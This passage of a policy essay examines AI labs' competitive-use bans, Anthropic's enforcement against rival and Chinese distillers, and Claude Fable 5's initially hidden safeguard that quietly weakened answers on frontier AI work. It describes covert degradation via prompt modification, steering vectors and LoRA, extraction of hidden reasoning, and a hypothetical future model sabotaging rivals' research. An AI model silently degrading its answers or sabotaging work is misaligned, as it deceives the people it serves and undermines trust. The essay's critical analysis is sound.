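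Its explanation is that a careful developer's pause may achieve little if others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the rest. This is a serious argument, and a sincere company could accept it. It also resembles the argument for the competitive-use clause, since both attribute the danger to less careful rivals. Both conclusions also suit Anthropic, which need not pause and may deny those rivals the use of Claude.

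Anthropic uses Claude for the same work that it forbids rivals to do with it. According to a summary by Fudan University, as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its internal repositories, up from less than 10% before early 2025. The most detailed outside evidence on the effects is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data.

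METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. So the danger in the third premise, a leading model speeding up the development of even more powerful ones, is already happening inside Anthropic.

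Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be a sound reason, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to any laboratory. But this concern, which is also why rivals may not use Claude for such work, prevents the public from checking how Anthropic uses it.

A company may ordinarily use a tool it builds and refuse to sell it to competitors. But as a safety policy, this makes sense only if Anthropic's own use is safer than a rival's would be, and outside reviews of that have been mixed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which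 covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes two limits on Anthropic's own AI development that Amodei announced on 30 November. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

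The 14-day wait is the closest Anthropic has come to applying its rule for competitors to itself. It is a much weaker restriction, because competitors may never use Claude to build a rival model. But with the wait, Anthropic concedes that using a new model to build the next one can be dangerous even when Anthropic does it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much these measures would slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the coming acceleration. In the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.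 Amodei also proposes that governments require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone full automation by about two months on the group's figures.

In judging Anthropic's priorities, how much the company gives up by delaying matters more than how far the delay postpones the danger. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore gives up more by delaying than by imposing a profitable contract clause, which makes the delay better evidence of good faith. But the forecasters' figures should temper this conclusion, because a delay that hardly slows a company's progress may not reduce its lead much either.

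### Jeremy Howard's proposal

In a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group fast.ai, suggests reversing the usual arrangement. He says the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He argues that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

The proposal shows something odd in the safety case for the clause, which restricts laboratories that are behind but not the leader. If the worry is that AI will improve itself too quickly, the best model is most dangerous when used in the laboratory that is already ahead. A laboratory two years behind could use Claude every day and only reach a point that others had already passed.

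Howard is wrong, though, that the frontier would stay still by definition, because the second-best laboratory could use the leader's model to overtake it. In an invented example, suppose laboratory A's model scores 100 on some measure of ability and laboratory B's scores 95, and that a laboratory gains 10 points a year with the help of the best model and 4 without it. Under Howard's rule, after a year A reaches 104 and B reaches 105. B is now the leader and must stop using its own best model, so in the second year B reaches 109 while A, with the help of B's model, reaches 114. In this example, the rule slows the frontier's progress over two years to 14 points, from the 20 it would have gained if A had been free to use its own model.

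The best reply to Howard is that his rule would give the leader's abilities to every competitor, including those with the weakest safeguards, and narrow the lead that might allow a careful company to slow down. It would also reward secrecy, because a laboratory that kept its best model private would not hold the top-ranked public model and so could keep using it. Every plausible leader would also have to agree to the rule in advance, since a company that adopted it alone would be overtaken.

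These are good reasons not to adopt the rule as Howard states it, but they don't justify the present arrangement. A waiting period could bar both a laboratory and its customers from using a much stronger model for frontier research for 60 or 90 days after it was trained. Afterwards, access could depend on safeguards. Amodei's proposed legislation covers the first part of this, because it would stop frontier developers from using their newest models to improve future ones. It would not change the contracts that keep rivals from using those models later.

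### Outside verdicts

Few outside critics have judged the competitive-use clauses separately from the companies that write them. The closest to a direct verdict is *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a June 2026 Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, who builds open models. The essay discusses Claude Fable 5's technical restriction on AI development work, which Anthropic had justified partly by its terms of service. Lambert thought Anthropic was consistent and within its rights in filtering requests about biology and cybersecurity, but the restriction on AI research looked to him far more like an attempt to protect the company's competitive position.

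If Chinese laboratories distill Claude simply by paying for it and using its answers in breach of the terms, Lambert has little sympathy for American companies that want governments to act against the laboratories. He would be more sympathetic if they were extracting hidden reasoning that Anthropic doesn't mean to sell. Lambert has a stake in this, since open models compete with Claude, but his distinction is sensible because a customer who breaks a commercial promise has not necessarily done anything dangerous.

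Broader criticism of Anthropic peaked on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares went on sale, with *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using safety to attract investors and employees, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the campaign, and Hiscott and Hendrycks count more than 1,000 signatories.

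The statement doesn't mention contract terms, and its signatories disagree about what a safe company would do. They include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster development under the name Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists Verdon among the prominent signers, along with Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Soares would presumably want Anthropic to share less with rival developers, while Verdon and Wolf might well want it to share more. The breadth of the coalition therefore strengthens the charge of hypocrisy, but it isn't evidence about whether a ban on competing models is wise.

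Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic has certainly weakened its pledges, but "quietly" poorly describes the February 2026 rewrite, which the company published with an explanation of what it had dropped and why. The statement is right that Anthropic both warns about self-improving AI and pursues it, and METR's figures support this. Whether that makes the company unsafe depends on the standard used, since Anthropic might be more careful than every other frontier developer and still not careful enough.

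More favourable judgements of Anthropic mostly concern particular actions. Lifland calls Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction, though he would prefer pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that the training delay is one of several costly steps, and that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

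Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this in part. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when circumstances left it no choice. He also doubts its "race to the top" strategy of competing at the frontier to spread good practices, because he argues that this competition encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well.

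That disagreement bears on the clause. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the whole industry more careful, protecting its lead has some safety value, which might justify a ban on competitive use. But if it mainly makes everyone hurry, the ban just helps one of the companies in the race.

OpenAI has received similar criticism, most of it about its structure. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business. The change may suggest a weaker commitment to safety, but a mission statement is a weak constraint either way, and Altman still commits the company to making safe systems in his 2026 principles.

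The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* looks at who has the power to enforce OpenAI's mission. A nonprofit foundation formally controls the business, and one year after the restructuring the site found that the company had met the minimum requirements for that control but not their intent. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the board of the business. This matters more for the Charter pledge than for the training ban, because if a safer rival came close to AGI, most of the people deciding whether to stop competing with it would be directors of the company that stood to lose.

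## Enforcement against rival developers

On 1 August 2025, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic has since acted against xAI and several Chinese developers, so most of the public record on enforcement concerns Anthropic's ban on competitive use rather than OpenAI's or Google's.

### OpenAI's loss of access to Claude

Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the period before GPT-5's launch. In *Claude API Controversy*, Crouse (2025) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that it is industry standard to evaluate other companies' systems to benchmark progress and improve safety.

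Both statements could be true. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and child sexual abuse material. That fits Wong's description, but it doesn't establish whether engineers were also using Claude Code to write OpenAI's software. Crouse takes Wong to be denying that they were, though the quoted words don't amount to a denial.

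Evaluating a competitor's model can also help a developer build a rival to it. If tests show that Claude fixes software bugs better than an unfinished GPT-5 does, OpenAI's engineers learn what to work on next. A test of how each model responds to someone in distress is easier to classify as safety work, but its results can also improve a competing product.

Anthropic said it would continue to allow API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse reports that Anthropic promised this to OpenAI in particular, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. Section D.4 of the commercial terms does not include the exemption, so a rival that relies on it needs Anthropic's approval. Neither company seems to have confirmed publicly that OpenAI got its access back. Wong called the cutoff disappointing and pointed out that OpenAI's API remained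 open to Anthropic.

### The joint evaluation of August 2025

On 27 August, less than four weeks after the cutoff, the two companies published safety tests of each other's models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* remarked on the timing. OpenAI (2025) says it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over a public API and compared them with the models that powered ChatGPT before GPT-5. It could have finished that work before August, so the tests don't show that Anthropic had restored OpenAI's access.

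Later evidence is no clearer. Fortune (2026) wrote in March that the companies had at times evaluated each other's models before release. That would imply a continuing arrangement, but Fortune may have been inaccurately describing the 2025 exercise, which covered only models that were already public.

For the exercise, each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at keeping a password secret when instructed to. They were less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. In tests of whether models invent facts, Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. Anthropic found weaknesses in OpenAI's models, including a willingness to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI warns against sweeping comparisons,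 because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them.

The exercise is a good reason to write the exemption into the contract. At present, Anthropic can decide which rivals may look for weaknesses in its models. A rival has the expertise to find these weaknesses and a commercial reason to publish them, and a company that cared about safety would want to know about them.

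### The cutoff of xAI

In January 2026, engineers at xAI found that Claude had stopped working in Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers. In an email quoted by the news site Storyboard18, xAI cofounder Tony Wu told staff that Anthropic appeared to be enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. He expected xAI to "take a hit on productivity", but thought the loss would force the company to develop its own coding products. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had restricted rival laboratories from using its models to train competitors to Claude Code, and that this was separate from its action against third-party tools the same week.

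The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* later relayed a more serious allegation from a report by The Information, that xAI had distilled Claude for months and that its engineers found ways to keep using Claude after the cutoff. If so, xAI's breach was much clearer than OpenAI's, because section D.4 expressly forbids training competing models. Musk has also testified in court that xAI "partially" used OpenAI's models to train its own model, Grok, and called this industry standard.

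By May 2026, Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* calls this ironic and quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic needed the capacity because its revenue and usage had grown about eightyfold, when it had planned for tenfold growth.

### The February 2026 accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's response. It attributed about four-fifths of them to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek.

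Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence" using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

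Anthropic supported its accusation with some evidence, but it published totals and descriptions rather than the underlying records, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The evidence is also stronger on who sent the requests than on how much they gained. Measuring the gain would require knowing which answers went into training and how the resulting model would have performed without them.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when the trade publication TechInformed covered the accusations. Fortune (2026) wrote that the line between illicit distillation and standard industry practice is unclear. Anthropic has since defined illicit distillation as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. A start-up that openly bought access to Claude and trained a small chatbot on its answers would breach section D.4, but its conduct would not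 meet this definition.

Anthropic could have closed all the fake accounts in these cases even if its terms had allowed customers to compete. It does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the three developers would have broken its rules whatever they used Claude for. Using fake accounts was a further violation.

OpenAI and Google joined Anthropic in February in saying that Chinese companies were harvesting their intellectual property in coordinated campaigns, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. OpenAI had been raising the issue since early 2025. Agreement among three competitors makes it less likely that one of them invented the problem, although all three benefit if governments take it seriously.

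### Alibaba and the summer campaigns

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators in June 2026. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory. According to Lawfare, the letter attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to the campaign. Anthropic made both a safety argument and a commercial one, warning that such campaigns would bring forward dangerous cyber capabilities in China, help the Chinese military and turn American investment into a "massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

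The Chinese state newspaper Global Times published a rebuttal, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper by the time of publication. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that distillation is common throughout the industry. Tian's point about double standards is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the charge of using thousands of fake accounts.

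By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime. The table compares Anthropic's February counts with those in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
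| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, but they don't all measure distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their models' work. Zhipu used most of its requests over ten days in June to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help with research on AI model design and with the infrastructure for building models, which is the kind of work Anthropic itself uses Claude for.

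Some of the new allegations are more serious than buying answers in breach of a contract. Nathan Lambert, who had little sympathy for companies complaining about that, said he would have more if distillers were extracting hidden reasoning. Anthropic now accuses at least four companies of extracting the reasoning that Claude writes before answering, which Anthropic normally shows customers only in summary. The forwarding also harmed DeepSeek's and Moonshot's customers, who didn't know that their requests, some containing passwords and confidential documents, were going to an American company.

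The US government has supported the accusations. In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another Chinese developer, StepFun. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, and say the companies copied versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude.

The advisory is also flawed, because its dates are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and GPT-5 did not launch until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still launched after the period they give.

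The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and that case appears to be Zhipu's. The agencies may have information that Anthropic did not publish. The discrepancy matters because Kimi K3 is the best example of a powerful open-weight model that might have gained its abilities from Claude.

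The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy is also hard to test. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes, the published figures do not measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on it. A company could send Claude 100 million requests and still make most of its progress through its own research.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

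OpenAI's best-known action against a rival relied on a contractual right to cancel after a change of ownership. In June 2026, SpaceX, which already owned xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that it completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, and said it would not provide future models in the meantime.

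OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it cannot be confident SpaceX will respect its terms. It cites Musk's admission about xAI and a contract that it says Twitter broke after Musk bought the company. It does not accuse Cursor of any breach, and it praises Cursor's work over nearly four years. It also argues that its forthcoming model, Astra, required a new level of accountability for how customers use it. Musk replied that he couldn't care less, according to The Free Press Journal.

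Developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). IDC also notes that the decision helps Codex, OpenAI's competing coding tool. OpenAI's distrust has a factual basis, since Musk made the admission under oath. But the decision only partly addresses OpenAI's concern, because the answers developers get through their own accounts still appear in software that SpaceX owns.

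Anthropic cofounder Tom Brown responded within hours of OpenAI's announcement by promising more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to The State of AI, an industry news site. A year earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn most Claude access from Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was buying it.

### Safety, rivalry and the choice of cases

These cases are not a representative sample of enforcement. Some became public because a company chose to announce them, and others because someone spoke to a journalist. Anthropic describes the misuse cases in its September report as the most notable and novel rather than typical. Such a report would probably never include a start-up that lost its account for training a small model, or a rival that Anthropic decided not to act against.

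We could infer little about motive even from a complete list of cases if all of them were like Alibaba's. A company would close thousands of fake accounts harvesting its model's answers whether it was worried about unsafe copies of the model or about losing sales.

Anthropic's treatment of SpaceX is more informative, because neither simple rivalry nor an overriding concern about copying would explain its support for Cursor. SpaceX sells a competing model, and its AI company had reportedly copied Claude and continued after losing access. Anthropic may have supported Cursor because it needed SpaceX's computing capacity and wanted to reach Cursor's users. IDC describes an alliance shaped by computing capacity, distribution and competitive interests.

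Anthropic can fairly argue that most people who use Claude in Cursor are not building a rival to it, and that supplying them does not require readmitting xAI's engineers. The same argument applied to Windsurf's users in 2025, but Anthropic had at least one other reason for its decision about Windsurf, a shortage of computing capacity. The contrast between the two cases is therefore only moderate evidence that a rival's usefulness as a partner affects how strictly Anthropic treats it.

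Anthropic has also published more about distillation by Chinese companies than about xAI's alleged distillation. It gave detailed accounts of the Chinese cases, with counts and dates, while the public knows about xAI's from a news report. Differences between the cases could justify this, since the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and were barred from Claude altogether, whereas xAI reportedly began with official access. But if the main danger is a capable copy of Claude without its safeguards, the public has reason to want the same information about an American copy.

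### Whether enforcement has slowed anyone

Closing accounts has not stopped the largest distillers. All three companies that Anthropic named in February appear again in its September report. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total that Anthropic had reported in February, though part of the increase may come from better detection. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to other accounts.

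The June letter does not seem to have deterred Alibaba either. Anthropic had attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba up to 5 June, and later raised the count for May to July to 151 million, so at least 122 million must have taken place after 5 June or been missed in the first count.

Partial enforcement may achieve little because distillers don't need all the data they collect. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If it had blocked 90% of Alibaba's requests between May and July, about 15 million would still have got through, nearly as many as it counted for all three companies in February. Account bans also can't stop developers from buying records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

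Bans could still cause delay. Suppose a laboratory needs 30 million exchanges and can collect 3 million a day, roughly Alibaba's peak rate, so that it finishes in 10 days. If enforcement cuts the rate to 1 million a day, the laboratory needs 30 days, and the original developer gains only 20. Wu's email suggests a different kind of delay at xAI, where engineers lost a tool they used every day. But Wu also expected the ban to push xAI to build a replacement.

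The gap between open-weight and proprietary models doesn't show how much effect enforcement has had. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the strongest American ones. Enforcement may have kept the gap from closing, but so may American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A distiller also has to wait for a model to come out before copying it, so its own models would lag somewhat even without enforcement. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the gap would have been without enforcement.

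The most encouraging evidence for Anthropic is that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, where Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, and eventually gave up. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. The safeguards protected Fable but moved the problem to other models, so their value to public safety depends on whether Anthropic's older models and other developers' models are protected too.

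Guarding one subject may also not be enough. Anthropic reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because better general reasoning improves both. This strengthens the safety case against large-scale distillation, but it also makes the risk hard to address by blocking only dangerous questions, since ordinary coding and data analysis can supply much of what a distiller needs.

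Developers are therefore starting to make their models' answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning for this purpose, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. Altering responses could work better than closing accounts, because a distiller might not notice that its data had got worse. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation might not notice either, and could go on relying on answers the provider had deliberately made worse.

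## Claude Fable 5: a contract term enforced inside the model

On 9 June 2026, three months before the agencies recommended a similar measure, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that made the model less useful to anyone developing frontier language models. Anthropic justified the safeguard partly by its ban on competing models. Within two days, it stopped hiding the safeguard but kept the restriction.

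### What Anthropic restricted

Fable 5 is one of two versions of the same model. Anthropic offers the other, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small number of vetted partners, and sells Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of both versions, lists four subjects that the extra safeguards cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and frontier AI development.

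For the first three subjects, customers could tell from the start when a safeguard had been applied. If a classifier flags a request in the Claude app, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason. The customer's software can then send the request to another model, or the customer can ask Anthropic to do this automatically.

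*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Simon Willison, 2026) preserves Anthropic's first description of the safeguard for frontier AI development. Anthropic's examples of such development were building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure that spreads training across many computers, and designing specialised AI chips. In this original version, Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

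Anthropic repeated the concern from its Risk Report about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. It added that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, and that a technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is reasonable, because a limit on the model also affects people who would ignore the contract, such as someone using a fake account.

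Some press reports got the mechanism wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model when a researcher used it to build an AI, but Anthropic had expressly ruled out switching models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, correctly reports that Fable 5 itself would give a deliberately weakened answer. The difference matters to customers. Anthropic publishes test scores for Opus 4.8, so customers who know that Opus wrote an answer have some idea how good it is, but nobody outside Anthropic knew how good a weakened Fable 5 was.

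### Three ways to weaken a model

Anthropic named three methods it might use. The simplest is prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives. Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to speed up a program that trains a model on 4,000 chips. Before the request reaches the model, Anthropic's system could add an instruction to keep the advice general. The user would see the general answer but not the instruction.

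A steering vector changes the model's calculations instead. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the activations for two sets of text, such as expert and amateur answers to the same programming questions, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a vector that points roughly from expert to amateur. While the model writes, the provider adds a multiple of this vector to the activations:

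h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the original activations at one layer, v for the steering vector and h′ for the altered activations. α sets the strength of the steering. When α is zero, the model behaves normally. As α rises, the answers should become more amateurish, and if it is too high, they stop making sense.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In LoRA, a common version, the provider trains two narrow tables of numbers and adds their product to one of the model's large tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, while two tables of 4,096 by 8 contain about 65,000, or 0.4% as many, so the add-on needs little compute to train and little storage. A provider could train one on mediocre answers about AI infrastructure and switch it on only for flagged requests.

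Anthropic did not specify how it would combine these methods or how much worse the answers would be. It expected little effect on the model's behaviour beyond the restricted work, and wrote that Claude would still respond helpfully. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and "apparent distress" in the model, though the version it launched did not increase the signs of distress. The prototypes' problems suggest that it is hard to make a model worse at one kind of work without disturbing how it reasons.

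### What 0.03% of traffic could mean

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If so, the safeguard could weaken a sizeable share of the answers those organisations received.

Suppose that 10,000 organisations send Fable 5 a million requests, an average of 100 each, and the safeguard affects 300 of those requests. Suppose also that all 300 come from 0.1% of the organisations, or 10 of them. If those 10 use the model at the average rate, they send 1,000 requests in total, and the safeguard affects 30% of their requests. If they use it at ten times the average rate, they send 10,000, and the share falls to 3%. At a hundred times the average rate, it is 0.3%.

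AI developers probably use coding models much more than most customers do, so 30% is likely too high. But these shares could also be too low, because "fewer than 0.1%" is an upper limit. If only 0.05% of organisations were affected, each share would double.

A safeguard's average effect across an organisation can also hide a much larger effect on one team. In a company of 1,000 engineers who all use Fable 5 equally, a team of 50 that builds systems for training models would send 5% of the company's requests. If a safeguard affected 3% of the company's requests, all of them from this team, it would affect 60% of the team's requests.

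Because the safeguard was hidden, it also gave users reason to doubt answers it had not affected. Suppose an engineer sends 1,000 requests, the safeguard spoils 30 of the answers, and Fable 5 gets 10% of the other 970 wrong for ordinary reasons. The engineer then has 127 bad answers and can't tell which 30 were spoiled deliberately. People usually respond to a bad answer by rephrasing the question or adding detail, which would be a waste of time if the provider was limiting the model on purpose.

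In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz extends this worry to customers whom the safeguard would never have affected. He argues that if 10% or 50% of organisations suspect Anthropic of tampering with their answers, the suspicion does more harm than ten times as many visible fallbacks would. He also saw many people on Twitter confidently assert that the true rate was well above Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%. They had no evidence, but no customer could have checked the estimate either.

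### The restriction on frontier development

The restriction is easier to defend than the secrecy. It fits Anthropic's safety reason better than section D.4 of the commercial terms does, because it applied only to building frontier models, while D.4 also covers a rival note-taking app.

Anthropic also gives a safety reason that its help article on training doesn't mention, which is that a future Claude model with bad goals might sabotage research at another AI company that relied on it. Anthropic is much less able to monitor Claude at other companies than at its own, though it thinks Mythos 5 is unlikely to attempt sabotage. It counts both its contractual ban and the new safeguards as moderate protection because they give frontier developers less opportunity or incentive to use Claude for important research. The sabotage argument applies even to a very careful rival, unlike the argument about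 weak safeguards.

Other parts of the system card fit the safety explanation less well. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 isn't close to replacing its researchers and doesn't dramatically speed up the company's progress, so the model falls below Anthropic's threshold for dangerous automation of AI research. Mowshowitz sees a tension between this conclusion and a safeguard against helping other developers. The two are compatible, because the threshold is very high and a model could help a rival a great deal without reaching it. But Anthropic is then applying a stricter standard to its rivals' use of the model than to its own, since its staff used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work before the release. Jeremy Howard's proposal would reverse this asymmetry.

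Anthropic also uses two names for the safeguard. Most of the system card refers to "frontier LLM development", but the heading of a section on the model's welfare calls the original version "our competitive use safeguards". This is only weak evidence of a commercial motive, since the phrase may just be borrowed from the contract. It does suggest that some people at Anthropic saw the safeguard as a way to enforce the ban on competition.

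Anthropic created programmes that give vetted organisations fuller access to its models for biology and cybersecurity, but it doesn't appear to have offered anything comparable for AI development. A university group that studies how training goes wrong, or a laboratory with better safeguards than Anthropic's, apparently can't apply to show that its work is beneficial the way a biologist can.

Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought the restriction would hold back medicine. In posts that Goldman quotes, he imagined Claude becoming "a bit dumb" about the AI part of a project on Alzheimer's disease. He probably overstates the intended effect, since a medical researcher training a model to read brain scans doesn't need a pretraining pipeline for a frontier language model. But classifiers make mistakes. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable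 is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release triggered a fallback to Opus.

Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep rivals from using its best model, whether its reasons are about safety, competition or both. That seems right, so the restriction reveals little about the company's priorities, since a company worried about either an AI race or its market share would want it. The lack of an exemption for researchers and careful rivals makes market share slightly more likely as the motive.

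### The argument over secrecy

Nathan Lambert objected mainly to the deception. In his essay for Interconnects, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned", meaning it works against the person it is supposed to serve. He worried that a future model might silently manipulate a workplace if it classified the work as unsafe, though he made clear that Anthropic had not done this. He also asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier for AI research, as it did for other subjects.

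Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He also found the company's justification, that AI might speed up its own development, rather like science fiction. METR later judged that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress, which weakens his second criticism but not his objection to the silence.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, worried about the effect on the cause of AI safety. In a post quoted by Goldman, he wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. This is a serious problem for a company that wants governments to believe its warnings. If people come to see safeguards as excuses, they may also resist the ones that prevent attacks on hospitals or stop models from helping with biological weapons.

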